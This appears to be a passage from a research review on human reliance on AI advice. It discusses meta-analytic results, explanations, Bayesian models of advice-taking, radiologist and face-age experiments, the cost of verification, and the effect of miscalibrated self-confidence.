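Seeing an AI make mistakes does not always stop people from using its advice. Tejeda Lemus, Kumar and Steyvers (2022), in *An Empirical Investigation of Reliance on AI-Assistance in a Noisy-Image Classification Task*, had 132 people identify objects in distorted photographs with help from VGG-19, an image-recognition network. The researchers prepared three versions, one less accurate than people, one about as accurate and one more accurate. Each participant used one version on 192 images and saw the right answer after every image, so they had many chances to see the AI fail. All three versions improved people's accuracy. Participants scored nearly as well as they would have if they had always known whether to trust their own answer or the AI's.

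These people may have done so well for several reasons. They could use the AI for one image and ignore it for the next, whereas Dietvorst and colleagues' participants had to accept or reject the model as a whole. They also saw how confident the AI was about each image. Tejeda Lemus and colleagues suggest that they benefited from being experts at recognising everyday objects and knowing when they were unsure, from having to rate their confidence, and from learning through feedback what the AI was good at. The experiment doesn't show which of these mattered most. Few people who ask an AI for legal or medical advice have any of these advantages.

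### Results across 106 experiments

Single experiments can find too much reliance or too little, so an average is useful. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Every experiment measured how well people did alone, the AI did alone and the two did together. The table gives the differences as Hedges' g, the gap between two averages in standard deviations. A g of 0.2 is usually considered small and 0.5 medium.

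| Human with AI, compared with | Hedges' g | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| The human alone | +0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| The better of human and AI | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| The better of the two, in tasks with a fixed set of options | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| The better of the two, in tasks that involve creating something | +0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |
| The better of the two, where the AI was better alone | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |
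| The better of the two, where the human was better alone | +0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |

AI therefore usually helped people, but the combination usually did worse than the better of the two alone. It commonly outperformed both only where people had been better than the AI to begin with. Combining the two looks more promising for creative tasks, such as writing, than for decisions, and the difference is statistically significant. But the gain in creative tasks is based on only 34 results and could be due to chance.

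Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate the importance of relative skill with experiments that used the same interface and an equally accurate AI for different tasks. People spotting fake hotel reviews were right 55% of the time alone, the AI was right 73% of the time, and together they reached 69%. People identifying birds were right 81% of the time alone, the AI was again right 73% of the time, and together they reached 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust the AI, while people who are bad at it override the AI at the wrong times.

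These averages don't show whether people follow an AI too much or too little. Like Maria in the earlier illustration, the people who judged hotel reviews may have followed the AI's advice about as often as they should have, but on the wrong reviews.

The average is also a poor guide to any particular system, because almost all of the variation between results (98%) reflects real differences between experiments rather than chance. In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input. Only three experiments assigned separate parts of the work to the person and the AI in advance. The newest experiments appeared about seven months after the release of ChatGPT, so the analysis contains little evidence about today's chatbots.

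### Explanations and forced thinking

Vaccaro and colleagues found that having the AI explain itself, an obvious way to help people recognise bad advice, had no significant effect on how well people and AI did together. Another meta-analysis, which *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* cites, found that AI assistance improved performance, but that adding explanations improved it no more than showing the AI's prediction alone.

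Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) offer a reason in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*. They noticed that explanations had helped in earlier studies only when the AI alone was more accurate than both the human and the best team. In that situation, people can score higher just by agreeing with the AI more often. So they chose an AI about as accurate as the participants for all three of their datasets, including the LSAT questions described earlier. If a person and an AI are equally accurate on yes-or-no questions, each is right in half of their disagreements, and deferring to the AI more often gains nothing on average.

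With this advantage removed, explanations no longer improved performance. They made people more likely to accept the AI's answer whether it was right or wrong. This is compatible with Guo and colleagues' finding that the main problem on the LSAT questions was that people had trouble telling the AI's right answers from its wrong ones.

Another approach is to use cognitive forcing functions, which are features that make people think before they accept an AI's answer, for instance by having them commit to their own answer before they see it. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) found that these features significantly reduced over-reliance compared with showing an explanation. They helped most among people who enjoy effortful thinking, who may have needed them least. People also tended to like and trust a design less when they performed better with it, which gives companies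 a reason not to build such features.

A feature that made people suspicious of all advice would reduce over-reliance, but it would also make them reject more good advice, so evaluating a feature requires measuring both effects.

### More agreement without better discrimination

The used-car experiment shows what people did with correct advice as well as with wrong advice. Besides its overall verdict on each car, GPT-5.1 gave one verdict based on the photographs and another based on the specifications. The researchers wanted to know whether people would rely on the AI more appropriately if they could see these separate verdicts and the reasons for them. Sixty participants saw only the overall verdict, and another sixty saw all three verdicts with an explanation for each. (Two further groups saw either the extra verdicts or an explanation of the overall one.)

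| | Overall verdict only | Three verdicts with explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Followed correct advice | 67.8% | 77.4% |
| Rejected wrong advice | 43.8% | 35.4% |
| Followed advice overall | 64.9% | 74.1% |
| Judged the price correctly | 61.8% | 66.9% |

The extra information made people more accurate, but it also made them agree with the AI more, almost regardless of whether it was right. They followed correct advice 9.6 percentage points more often and wrong advice 8.4 points more often. If the information had helped them tell good advice from bad, they should have followed correct advice more often without also following more of the wrong advice.

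Their accuracy rose because the AI was right three times out of four. Under Schoeffer and colleagues' formula, blindly following such an AI adds 5 points of accuracy for every 10 points of added agreement. Participants who saw everything agreed with the AI 9.2 points more often, which would have raised their accuracy by 4.6 points if they had chosen the extra cases at random. It actually rose by 5.1 points. If people had been better than the AI at judging prices, the same change in behaviour could have made them less accurate.

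When GPT-5.1 reached the same verdict from a car's photographs as from its specifications, showing participants both verdicts raised their acceptance of correct advice from 70.8% to 80.0% and cut their rejection of wrong advice from 37.5% to 25.0%. When the two verdicts conflicted, showing them made almost no difference. Participants seem to have taken agreement as a sign that the AI was right, although the researchers had selected cars so that it was right 75% of the time whether or not the verdicts agreed. Both verdicts also came from the same model, so their agreement was weaker evidence than agreement between independent sources would be.

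Participants had some reason to make this mistake. In ordinary use, an AI whose partial verdicts agree may well be right more often, and participants received no feedback that could have taught them otherwise. They also earned a fixed fee, so they had no financial reason to check carefully. Because only a quarter of the advice was wrong, the fall in rejections of wrong advice is less certain than the rise in acceptance of correct advice. The experiment used only GPT-5.1, so it doesn't show whether people would respond the same way to a newer model.

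### What changes with language models

The car experiment used a language model, GPT-5.1, but reduced its advice to one of two words plus a short explanation. Chatbots usually give much longer answers, and people can ask follow-up questions. Ibrahim and colleagues argue that the standard measures of reliance don't work for such exchanges because they assume a single piece of advice, a clear moment of decision and a known right answer.

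Suppose a tenant asks a chatbot whether her landlord can keep her deposit. The answer makes ten claims, one of them false. She uses six of them in a letter, including the false one, and then asks two more questions. She has neither fully accepted nor fully rejected the advice. A researcher could score each claim separately, but the false one might be harmless or might lose her the deposit. It is also hard to know what she would have written on her own, because the chatbot's first answer prompted her later questions.

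Ibrahim and colleagues suggest measuring how much of the AI's text remains in the user's final version, tracking its influence from one turn to the next, and recording whether people check sources. Welzel and Vincent (2026) tried the first of these in *Overreliance in Writing Tasks*. They had 47 people read a short story by O. Henry and write two responses to it, one with an AI suggestion and one without. They then compared each response with the suggestion for that task, whether or not the writer had seen it. The responses written without a suggestion served as a baseline, since people writing about the same story will use some of the same words.

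For an analytical question, the AI suggested a complete answer, and the share of distinct words that the response and the suggestion had in common rose from 10.4% to 12.8%. Responses also matched the suggestion's emotional tone more closely. For a creative task, the AI offered only bullet points, and tone was the only measure that changed significantly. Of the 47 people, 37 said they had used the suggestion, more often for general direction than for wording. So the suggestions influenced what people wrote, though people didn't copy much of them. A complete answer may influence people more than an outline does, although the tasks differed too.

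Welzel and Vincent call this adoption rather than over-reliance. They had checked the suggestions for accuracy, so participants had no errors to catch, and they didn't assess whether the writing got better or worse. They excluded 7 of their original 54 participants for using outside tools even though the instructions forbade external language models.

People may not notice how much an AI's text has influenced them. *First Impressions* (Wang, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) showed 278 people four products from Amazon, each with customer reviews and a summary based on those written by Amazon's AI. Participants rated each product after reading the description, again after reading either the summary or the reviews, and once more after reading the other. The summaries had more influence when people saw them first, while the reviews had a similar influence whether they came first or second. Participants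 consistently rated the reviews as more helpful, even though the summaries sometimes changed their opinions more. Wang and colleagues conclude that people may underestimate how much they rely on summaries, though participants could rate a summary as less helpful without denying that it influenced them.

A summary saves people from reading the reviews, but they can only find out whether it is accurate by reading them. Much advice from language models has the same problem. Welzel and Vincent describe earlier research by Vasconcelos and colleagues in which explanations reduced over-reliance only if they made checking the AI's advice easier or more worthwhile than trusting it. If a memo has 20 references, each of which takes five minutes to check and has a 1% chance of being wrong, a full check takes 100 minutes and finds an error in fewer than one memo in five. That may be a waste of time for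 an informal note, but it is well worth doing before a court hearing. Ibrahim and colleagues mention lawyers who submitted a brief with six citations to cases that did not exist. Whether someone relies too much on such a memo therefore depends on the stakes and how long checking takes, as well as on the AI's accuracy.

Where there is no right answer, Ibrahim and colleagues propose judging reliance by what happens to the user. By their definition, a person over-relies if she relies on the AI and doesn't achieve what she wanted. This would allow researchers to study career advice or emotional support, but it brings back the problem of hindsight. Someone who follows a chatbot's sensible plan for a job interview and loses the job to a better candidate would count as over-relying.

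Ibrahim and colleagues acknowledge that there is still little evidence of how common over-reliance on language models is. The few experiments that measure it mostly ask people whether single statements are true. The researchers also went through 1,339 reported incidents involving AI of all kinds, using three language models to pick out those in which people had relied on a system without adequate checks. The number of such incidents rose between 2015 and 2025 as AI spread, and their share of all incidents stayed substantial. But these reports can't show whether over-reliance is more common than under-reliance, because under-reliance is probably reported less often. A lawyer who cites a fictitious case may end up in the news, but a patient who ignores a chatbot's correct advice to see a doctor probably won't.

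## What decides whether a person follows AI advice?

A clinician who rejects a correct suggestion from her software may doubt the software, feel sure of herself, misjudge how much the suggestion adds to what she already knows, or have no time to look into it. Psychologists and economists have built several models of this choice. The models give different causes the most weight, and so imply different ways to change her behaviour.

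### Trust compared with self-confidence

The simplest model comes from research on factory automation. In *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation* (1994), John Lee and Neville Moray proposed that operators use an automatic controller when their trust in it exceeds their confidence in their own manual control, and take over when it doesn't. Their participants ran a simulated pasteurisation plant that they could control by hand or automatically. Trust and self-confidence, together with each person's general preference for manual or automatic control, accounted for most of the variation in their use of the automation.

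If the model is right, two people who trust a system equally may treat it differently, and raising someone's trust won't change what she does if her self-confidence is still higher. The model also fits Logg and colleagues' finding that people were less likely to choose an algorithm's estimate when the alternative was their own than when it was another participant's.

Trust and self-confidence are easier to compare if both are judgements of competence. In two experiments with a simulated industrial process, *Trust in automation. Part II* found that operators' ratings of trust depended mainly on how competent they thought the automation was. Still, a trust rating of 7 is not necessarily higher than a self-confidence rating of 6, because the two ratings use different scales. Parasuraman and Riley add that workload and risk also affect the use of automation, and that use is hard to predict because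 such factors interact and people differ widely.

### Weighing advice by its reliability

A person's confidence and an AI's accuracy can be compared when both are expressed as probabilities. Suppose a clinician has to decide whether an infection is viral or bacterial, and the two are equally common. After examining the patient, she is 70% sure it is viral. An AI then says it is bacterial, and the AI is right 80% of the time for both types of infection.

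Bayes' rule gives the new probability that she was right. The AI says "bacterial" in 20% of viral cases and 80% of bacterial ones. She was 70% sure the case was viral, so the weights are 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14 for viral and 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24 for bacterial. The probability that she was right is now 0.14/(0.14 + 0.24), or 37%, so she should switch. If she had been 90% sure, the weights would have been 0.18 and 0.08, and she should have kept her answer because it would still have had a 69% chance of being right.

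| Her confidence before the advice | After the AI agrees | After the AI disagrees |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 86% | 27% |
| 70% | 90% | 37% |
| 80% | 94% | 50% |
| 90% | 97% | 69% |

A person should switch to the AI's answer exactly when the AI's accuracy exceeds her confidence in her own answer. This is Lee and Moray's rule, applied to each case separately and with probabilities instead of ratings. The ideal decision-maker in Guo and colleagues' rational benchmark reasons the same way.

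The calculation assumes that, for a given type of infection, the AI is no more likely to be wrong when she is wrong. This assumption often fails because both may rely on the same test result. If her 70% already reflects everything the AI used, the AI's agreement should leave it at 70% rather than raise it to 90%.

*A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) models the effect of overlap, the share of the AI's information that is redundant given what the person knows. In the model, the benefit of advice is the value of the new information minus a penalty for combining it badly with what the person already knows. A person who treats the AI's information as separate from her own counts the shared evidence twice. With little overlap, she still benefits from the advice. With moderate overlap, a weak AI makes her decisions worse, and only a strong one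 improves them. With high overlap, the best decisions come from either her or the AI deciding alone.

In this model, an AI that keeps improving eventually does best alone, unless people learn to use its advice better. These conclusions follow from assumptions rather than experiments, but they show why an AI's accuracy is a poor guide to its value as an adviser. For a very rare disease, for example, neither the clinician's bedside findings nor the AI's analysis of laboratory results may justify treatment on its own, but the two together might. The AI is then more useful as an adviser than it would be working alone.

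### How radiologists combined AI predictions with their own judgement

Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, tested how professionals combine AI advice with their own judgment by having 227 radiologists read chest X-rays, with or without an AI's predictions and with or without the patient's clinical history. For each possible abnormality, the radiologists gave a probability and said whether the patient needed treatment or follow-up. The AI, a 2019 system called CheXpert, based its probabilities on the X-ray alone. Many chest conditions have no definitive test, so the researchers judged accuracy against the averaged opinion of five chest specialists.

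The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. When they saw its predictions, the average gap between their reported probabilities and those predictions shrank by 18.3%, but their accuracy did not improve on average. Clinical history reduced their average error by 4.0%, so they could use information that the AI lacked.

The average was flat because gains in some cases offset losses in others. The AI's predictions helped when the AI was confident that an abnormality was absent, and when the radiologist had been unsure. They did harm when the AI was unsure, and when the radiologist had been confident that an abnormality was absent. Extra information would not, on average, hurt a Bayesian with correct beliefs, because she could ignore it when it was worthless.

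To explain the losses, Agarwal and colleagues used a formula that allows for two departures from Bayes' rule:

log odds after the advice = b × (evidence from the AI) + d × (log odds before the advice)

The odds are the probability of an abnormality divided by the probability that there is none. A Bayesian radiologist would set both b, the weight on the AI's evidence, and d, the weight on her own, to 1, and would count only the evidence that the AI adds to hers. In the model that best described the radiologists, d was close to 1 and b was lower, so they gave the AI's evidence too little weight, which Agarwal and colleagues call automation neglect. The radiologists also treated the AI's evidence as independent of their own, although both came partly from the same X-ray.

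In the infection example, a clinician with b = 0.5 would go from 70% sure to 54% sure after the AI disagreed, and would wrongly keep her answer. Underweighting alone wastes good advice but cannot make it harmful. She moves in the right direction but not far enough, so she switches only when a Bayesian would also switch.

Treating the AI's evidence as independent can do harm. Suppose 10% of patients have a certain condition. A faint shadow on an X-ray makes a radiologist 30% sure that a patient has it, and the AI gives 40% based on the same shadow alone. If she has already judged the shadow correctly, she should stay at 30%. But if she treats the AI's figure as separate evidence, she will multiply her odds by six, because the odds at 40% are six times the odds at 10%. That takes her to 72%. Even if she gives the AI's evidence only half weight (b = 0.5), she reaches 51%, so an uncertain prediction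 has changed her answer from "no" to "yes". Someone can therefore give an AI too little weight and still be worse off for having seen its answer.

Lack of effort is an unlikely explanation for these results. Agarwal and colleagues offered some radiologists a bonus for accuracy, but it did not significantly change the effects of the predictions. The radiologists also spent about 4% longer on each patient when they saw the AI's predictions. The effects may differ in size with a newer AI, especially one that can read clinical history. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that, with the AI they tested, either the radiologist or the AI should decide most cases alone, unless radiologists can learn to combine the information correctly. *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI* (2026) reanalyzes the radiologist data to study calibration.

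### Large changes of belief that leave the answer the same

CheXpert gave probabilities, but many systems give only a verdict. In *Learning from an Unknown DGP*, Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid (2026) studied how people respond to verdicts from an AI whose workings they don't know. ("DGP" means data-generating process, here how the AI arrives at its verdicts.) They showed 377 people in the United States 160 photographs of faces. For each face, participants estimated the probability that the person was over 21, saw the AI's verdict of "More likely Over 21" or "More likely Under 21", and could then revise their estimate.

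The AI was right about 76% of the faces. Participants' first estimates were on the correct side of 50% for 61.8% of the faces, and their final estimates for 66.2%. They left their estimate unchanged 78.6% of the time, mostly when it already agreed with the AI's verdict. The table covers the cases where the AI contradicted them. The last column applies Bayes' rule to the AI's actual error rates, assuming independent errors.

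| First belief that the person was over 21 | AI's verdict | Average move towards the AI | Move under Bayes' rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–10% | Over 21 | 29 points | about 4 points |
| 40–50% | Over 21 | 8 points | about 24 points |
| 50–60% | Under 21 | 8 points | about 32 points |
| 90–100% | Under 21 | 20 points | about 7 points |

Participants changed their beliefs too much when they had been almost certain and too little when they had been unsure. The weighted formula that fitted the radiologists can't produce this pattern, because it makes the smallest changes to beliefs near 0% and 100%. It captured only 42% of the predictable variation in the average beliefs.

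A simpler rule captured 91%. Under this rule, people keep their belief if they already think the AI's answer is the more likely one, and otherwise move 56% of the way towards 50%. Someone who starts out giving the AI's answer a 2.5% chance would end at 29%, close to the 32% that Kovach and colleagues observed.

However, people who followed this rule exactly would never switch to the AI's answer, because they would stop short of 50%. A more flexible version lets people aim beyond 50%. With the values that Kovach and colleagues estimated, someone who sees the verdict "Over 21" moves 41% of the way from their starting belief towards 68%. That takes them past 50% only if they started above about 37%, whereas a Bayesian would switch from any starting point above about 27%. The largest changes of belief therefore did little to increase reliance, because someone who goes from 2.5% to 32% still thinks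 the person is under 21.

Those large changes may be less irrational than they look. Participants typically gave their first figure after about four seconds, and someone who moves a slider to 2% may not be that certain. Being contradicted may prompt them to look again and correct an exaggerated first answer. About two-thirds of participants fitted the flexible rule better than the weighted Bayesian formula, and the rest fitted the formula better.

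Telling half the participants how accurate the AI was, and how often it erred in each direction, made little difference to how they revised their beliefs. The two groups' average estimates of the AI's overall accuracy were almost the same anyway (68% and 67%).

When the AI contradicted them, participants moved on average 34% of the way to the point they were aiming for. This share was 3.4 percentage points higher for every 10 points of accuracy they attributed to the AI, and 2.8 points lower for every 10 points of confidence in their own first answers. Lee and Moray's model would predict both relationships. But participants gave these ratings after the task, so someone who had followed the AI often may have decided afterwards that it must have been good.

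### Inferring reliance when there is no first answer

These studies recorded what people thought before they saw any advice. In ordinary use, the AI's answer is often on the screen from the start. Tejeda, Kumar, Smyth and Steyvers (2022), in *AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, designed a model that infers reliance without asking for a first answer. Participants classified some images alone and others with the AI's answer beside them. The model uses the images classified alone to estimate each person's skill and each image's difficulty. It then estimates what a person would probably have answered without help, and attributes any extra agreement with the AI to reliance.

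For example, suppose 30% of people call a blurred picture a dog when they see it alone, but 65% do when the AI calls it a dog. If a share r of the other 70% adopted the AI's answer, then 0.30 + 0.70r = 0.65, so r is 0.5. In the full model, r can vary with how confident the person and the AI are. Tejeda and colleagues also ran an experiment in which people answered before seeing the advice, and the strategies the model inferred closely matched what people did. The method assumes that seeing the AI's answer does not change what people see in the image. If the word "dog" helps someone make out an ear, the model counts the improved perception as reliance.

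Li and Steyvers used a similar approach to split trust in an AI into two parts:

log odds that the AI is right = baseline trust + sensitivity × log odds of the AI's displayed confidence

Baseline trust raises or lowers a person's estimate of how likely the AI is to be right, regardless of the confidence figure it displays. Sensitivity is how much the person responds to differences between those figures. Both change after feedback, and they change more when the result is more surprising. In one version of the experiment, the AI was right more often when it displayed low confidence. In that version, 44% of participants failed to learn the pattern, compared with fewer than 15% in each of the others. By the end, the estimated sensitivity of those who failed was close to zero, so they had apparently stopped using the figure without learning that low confidence meant the AI was more likely to be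 right.

Other models are built to predict what a person will do next. *Selectively Providing Reliance Calibration Cues With Reliance Prediction* (2023) uses a person's history with the AI, including whether their own answers matched the AI's, to predict whether they will hand it a task. When people hand over a task, they give no answer of their own to compare, so that history is little evidence of how well they think the AI performs. Such models may also explain little, even when they predict well. *Decoding AI's Nudge* (2024) objects that black-box models of human behaviour make it hard to identify the thinking behind a decision.

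### The cost of checking

In the models so far, people follow advice because of what they believe, but they may also follow it because checking takes time. Vasconcelos and colleagues tested this by having people solve mazes with an AI's help. How much people over-relied on the AI depended on how hard the maze was, how hard the explanation was to use, and how much money was at stake.

Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, worked out what a rational worker would do when checking is costly. She can do a task herself, hand it to an AI, or hand it over and check the result. If she finds an error, she does the task again herself. Her chance of success with the AI is then

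AI's accuracy + (1 − AI's accuracy) × share of errors she detects × her own accuracy

Suppose a worker needs 30 minutes to do a task by hand and gets it right 75% of the time. The AI takes no time and is right 65% of the time. A check finds 60% of the AI's errors, and redoing those tasks by hand raises the success rate to 0.65 + 0.35 × 0.6 × 0.75, or about 81%. She considers a failure as bad as losing 100 minutes, and her employer considers it as bad as losing 400. The table gives the expected loss in minutes for each of them, counting her time and the risk of failure.

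| | Success rate | Worker's cost | Employer's cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| By hand | 75% | 55 minutes | 130 minutes |
| AI, unchecked | 65% | 35 minutes | 140 minutes |
| AI, with a 20-minute check | 81% | 46 minutes | 103 minutes |
| AI, with a 5-minute check | 81% | 31 minutes | 88 minutes |

If checking the AI's output takes 20 minutes, the worker's best option is to accept it unchecked, which is the worst option for her employer. She accepts it even though she trusts the AI no more than herself and knows it is wrong more often than she is.

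The change in behaviour is also sudden. Checking is worthwhile for her if it takes 9 minutes but not if it takes 10, so two nearly identical workers could have success rates of 81% and 65%. Huang and colleagues prove that such abrupt switches occur under fairly general assumptions about the costs and benefits. They conclude that AI can make some workers less valuable to their employer even when every worker acts rationally.

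The effort of checking AI advice seems to matter more for some tasks than others. A worker can check a calculation by repeating it, but a radiologist who looks at a scan for longer may still not know whether she or the AI is right. The bonus in Agarwal and colleagues' experiment did not help radiologists use the predictions better, which suggests that they had difficulty combining the evidence rather than that they were unwilling to try.

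### Sensitivity and threshold

Signal detection theory distinguishes two reasons a person might accept wrong advice. She may have low sensitivity, meaning she has trouble telling right advice from wrong, or a low decision threshold, meaning she accepts advice even when the signs that it is right are weak.

Suppose three people each receive 100 right and 100 wrong pieces of advice:

| | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice accepted | Sensitivity (d′) | Threshold |
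|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 84 | 50 | 1 | low |
| Ben | 50 | 16 | 1 | high |
| Carla | 84 | 16 | 2 | neutral |

Researchers calculate d′ by converting both acceptance rates into standard deviations on a normal curve and subtracting the value for wrong answers from the value for right ones. Anna accepts many more wrong answers than Ben, but she is no worse at telling them from right ones. She could get Ben's results by being stricter. To get Carla's results, either of them would have to learn something new about when the AI errs.

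The best threshold for accepting advice depends on how often the advice is right. Anna and Ben each judge 67% of this advice correctly. If the AI were right 80% of the time and they accepted the same shares of right and wrong advice as before, Anna would judge 77% correctly and Ben 57%.

In the used-car experiment, three verdicts with explanations led participants to accept both right and wrong advice more often. The same calculation, applied to the group figures, gives a rise in d′ from only 0.31 to 0.38, so most of the change was a lower threshold for accepting advice. In Li and Steyvers's experiment, feedback mainly raised d′ when the AI's displayed confidence was neither inflated nor deflated. Participants' acceptance of right answers rose from 72% to 90% and of wrong answers fell from 48% to 18%, so d′ rose from about 0.6 to 2.2, with little change in the threshold.

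### Which models can separate self-confidence from trust?

Suppose the clinician who was 90% sure of a viral infection used to keep her answer when the AI disagreed, but now switches in similar cases. She may have become less sure of herself or more trusting of the AI, and her final answers would be the same either way.

Her probabilities before and after the advice can show whether her self-confidence or her trust in the AI has changed. If she now starts at 70% and drops to 37%, she still treats the AI as right 80% of the time, so only her self-confidence has fallen. If she still starts at 90% but drops to 32%, she now treats the AI as right 95% of the time, so her trust has risen.

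| Model | Can it separate the two? |
|---|---|
| Trust compared with self-confidence | Only with separate ratings of each, because choices depend on the difference |
| Bayesian and weighted Bayesian | Yes, with probabilities from before and after the advice |
| Inferred reliance | Not from agreement with the AI alone; it also needs ratings of confidence |
| Cost of checking | Not from choices alone, because cheaper or dearer checking can also change them |
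| Signal detection | No, because either change can lower the threshold for accepting advice |

Researchers can draw the wrong conclusion even from the Bayesian models if they study only one kind of case. The clinician may still report 90% but trust that figure less, and so give it up more easily when the AI disagrees. In the weighted formula, d falls while b stays the same. Researchers can't distinguish this from greater trust in the AI using a single disagreement. They need cases in which her first belief varies while the AI's evidence stays equally strong. Lower trust in her own judgement makes the most difference where she started out nearly certain and none where she started at 50%, whereas greater trust in the AI adds the same amount to the log odds wherever she started.

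## How does misjudging one's own ability affect reliance?

A clinician who is too sure of her answers will reject advice that she should accept. Suppose she feels 85% sure of each viral-or-bacterial diagnosis but is right on only 65% of them, while the AI is right on 80%. She keeps her answer whenever the two disagree, because her confidence is higher than the AI's accuracy. If their errors are independent, she is right in only 32% of those disagreements and the AI in 68%. Too little confidence causes the opposite mistake. If she were right 85% of the time but felt only 60% sure, she would switch in every disagreement, although her answer would be right in 59% of them.

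### People who overestimate their scores

He, Kuiper and Gadiraju (2023), in *Knowing About Knowing*, looked for this pattern in 249 people who answered logic questions, each with a short passage and four possible answers. Participants followed the three-step procedure for a first set of six questions, four more in the middle and a last set of six, and earned £0.10 for each correct decision. The researchers set the AI to be right on four questions in each set of six.

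After each set, participants estimated how many of their six final answers were correct. The researchers subtracted the true number from this estimate, so a positive result meant overestimation. On the first set, 101 people overestimated their score.

| First six questions | Underestimated their score | Estimated it correctly | Overestimated it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final answers correct | 72% | 61% | 45% |
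| Switched to the AI's answer after disagreeing | 50% | 53% | 32% |
| Correct switches, as a share of those possible | 65% | 58% | 27% |
| Correct refusals, as a share of those possible | 67% | 41% | 27% |

People who overestimated their scores switched to the AI's answer much less often than the others, and He and colleagues conclude that overestimating one's competence leads to under-reliance. The three groups reported about equal trust in the AI on a questionnaire, so differences in trust don't seem to explain the result.

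People who overestimated their scores also had the lowest rate of correct refusals (last row of the table), meaning they were the worst at keeping right answers when the AI was wrong. Overconfidence does not explain this well, because it should make people keep their answers, right or wrong.

### The Dunning-Kruger effect and regression to the mean

He and colleagues based their study on the Dunning-Kruger effect, the finding that people who are bad at a task tend to overestimate how well they did, while people who are good at it tend to underestimate. In Kruger and Dunning's original 1999 work, students in the lowest-scoring quarter placed themselves at the 62nd percentile on average, which *Your Students Don't Use LLMs Like You Wish They Did* (2026) describes as a 50-point overestimate. The usual explanation is that judging an answer takes much the same skill as producing it, so people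 who lack that skill also have trouble noticing their own mistakes.

The logic experiment showed the same pattern. Of the 63 people who scored lowest on the first set, 46 overestimated their scores, compared with 7 of the 63 who scored highest.

Regression to the mean can produce this pattern even if everyone judges themselves equally well. A test score depends partly on luck, so a group chosen for its low scores will include many unlucky people. Suppose 1,000 people each have a 60% chance of getting any question right, and all of them guess that they got 4 out of 6. By chance, about 456 of them will score 3 or less and count as overestimating, while about 233 will score 5 or 6 and count as underestimating. The first group averages 2.5 correct answers and the second 5.2, but on another six questions both would average 3.6.

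Fernandes, Villa and colleagues (2024), in *AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser*, acknowledge that some researchers regard the Dunning-Kruger effect as a statistical artefact for reasons like this. But using a model that allows for random error in self-assessment, they still found the effect in data from 3,543 people who had solved logic problems without AI. The effect may therefore be real, even if simple comparisons of high and low scorers exaggerate it.

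He and colleagues' result on reliance has a further problem, because they measured overestimation and reliance on the same six questions. Suppose two participants each expect to get 4 right. On one question, both start with a wrong answer and see correct advice. One switches and finishes with 4, while the other refuses and finishes with 3. The second participant was no more confident than the first, but refusing the advice lowered both her switching rate and her score, so she counts as having overestimated her score.

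A fairer test would classify people by the first six questions and compare their reliance on the last six. The paper's averages allow a rough version of this for 87 people, who had all misjudged their first score and then received a tutorial. On the last set, those who had overestimated their first score agreed with the AI on 57% of questions, compared with 70% for those who had underestimated it. That gap is unlikely to be chance, although some of it may come from people's first answers already matching the AI's. The gap in switching (36% against 48%) could easily be chance. People who overestimate themselves may well rely less on the AI, but the evidence is much weaker than it appears from the first set.

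### The tutorial

The tutorial was meant to correct people's views of their own ability. About half of the participants received feedback on the four middle questions, where the AI was right twice and wrong twice. They saw the correct answer and, if they had answered incorrectly, an explanation of why their choice was wrong. The rest answered the same questions without feedback.

Among the 87 people who had misjudged their first score, the average error in their estimates fell from 1.67 questions to 1.14. Those who had overestimated their score then seemed to rely on the AI more appropriately. Their correct switches rose from 24% to 36% of those possible, and their correct refusals from 29% to 52%, though neither change met the strict threshold He and colleagues had set because they were testing several hypotheses. Among those who had underestimated their score, however, accuracy fell from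 73% to 55% and correct refusals from 72% to 30%.

He and colleagues conclude that the tutorial helped the first group but could harm the second. They suggest that people who had underestimated themselves may have come to feel superior to the AI or lost trust in it after seeing its mistakes. Either change should have made them switch to its answers less often, but they switched in 48% of disagreements after the tutorial, compared with 47% before it.

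Regression to the mean would also make the first group improve and the second get worse, even if the tutorial did nothing. Their scores ended up close together, at 51% and 55%, much as those of the 1,000 identical people would. Isolating the tutorial's effect would require comparing people who overestimated themselves and got it with similar people who didn't, but the before-and-after tests covered only people who got it. When He and colleagues compared all participants who got the tutorial with all who didn't, they found no significant difference in accuracy or reliance on the last set. They think the benefit to one group cancelled the harm to the other, but the tutorial may also have had little effect on either.

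### Ability, beliefs and calibration

Caplin, Deming and colleagues (2024), in *The ABC's of Who Benefits from Working with AI*, measured self-knowledge and the benefit of advice on different questions. Their 732 participants did the same task as those of Kovach and colleagues, giving the probability that the person in each of 160 photographs was over 21. A randomly chosen 493 saw an AI's probability beside half of the photographs, and the rest worked alone throughout. The researchers told these 493 that the AI was more accurate than the average person but less accurate than the best.

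Caplin and colleagues measured each person's ability and calibration using photographs judged without AI. Ability was the share of faces the person put on the correct side of 50%. Calibration was the gap between the person's average confidence and this share, so a smaller gap meant better calibration. The researchers used the other photographs to measure how much the AI helped.

AI assistance raised accuracy by an average of 6.9 percentage points, from 65.5%. People with lower ability gained more, as expected, since the AI was more accurate than about 94% of participants working alone. At equal ability, better-calibrated people gained more. The table shows the gains that the researchers' statistical model predicts for people one standard deviation above or below average on each measure.

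| Predicted gain from AI | Poorly calibrated | Well calibrated |
|---|---|---|
| Lower ability | 7.0 points | 9.7 points |
| Higher ability | 2.7 points | 5.4 points |

People who were bad at the task and knew it gained the most from the AI. The AI narrowed the gap between them and well-calibrated people of higher ability, but they would still be less accurate, at about 72% against 75%.

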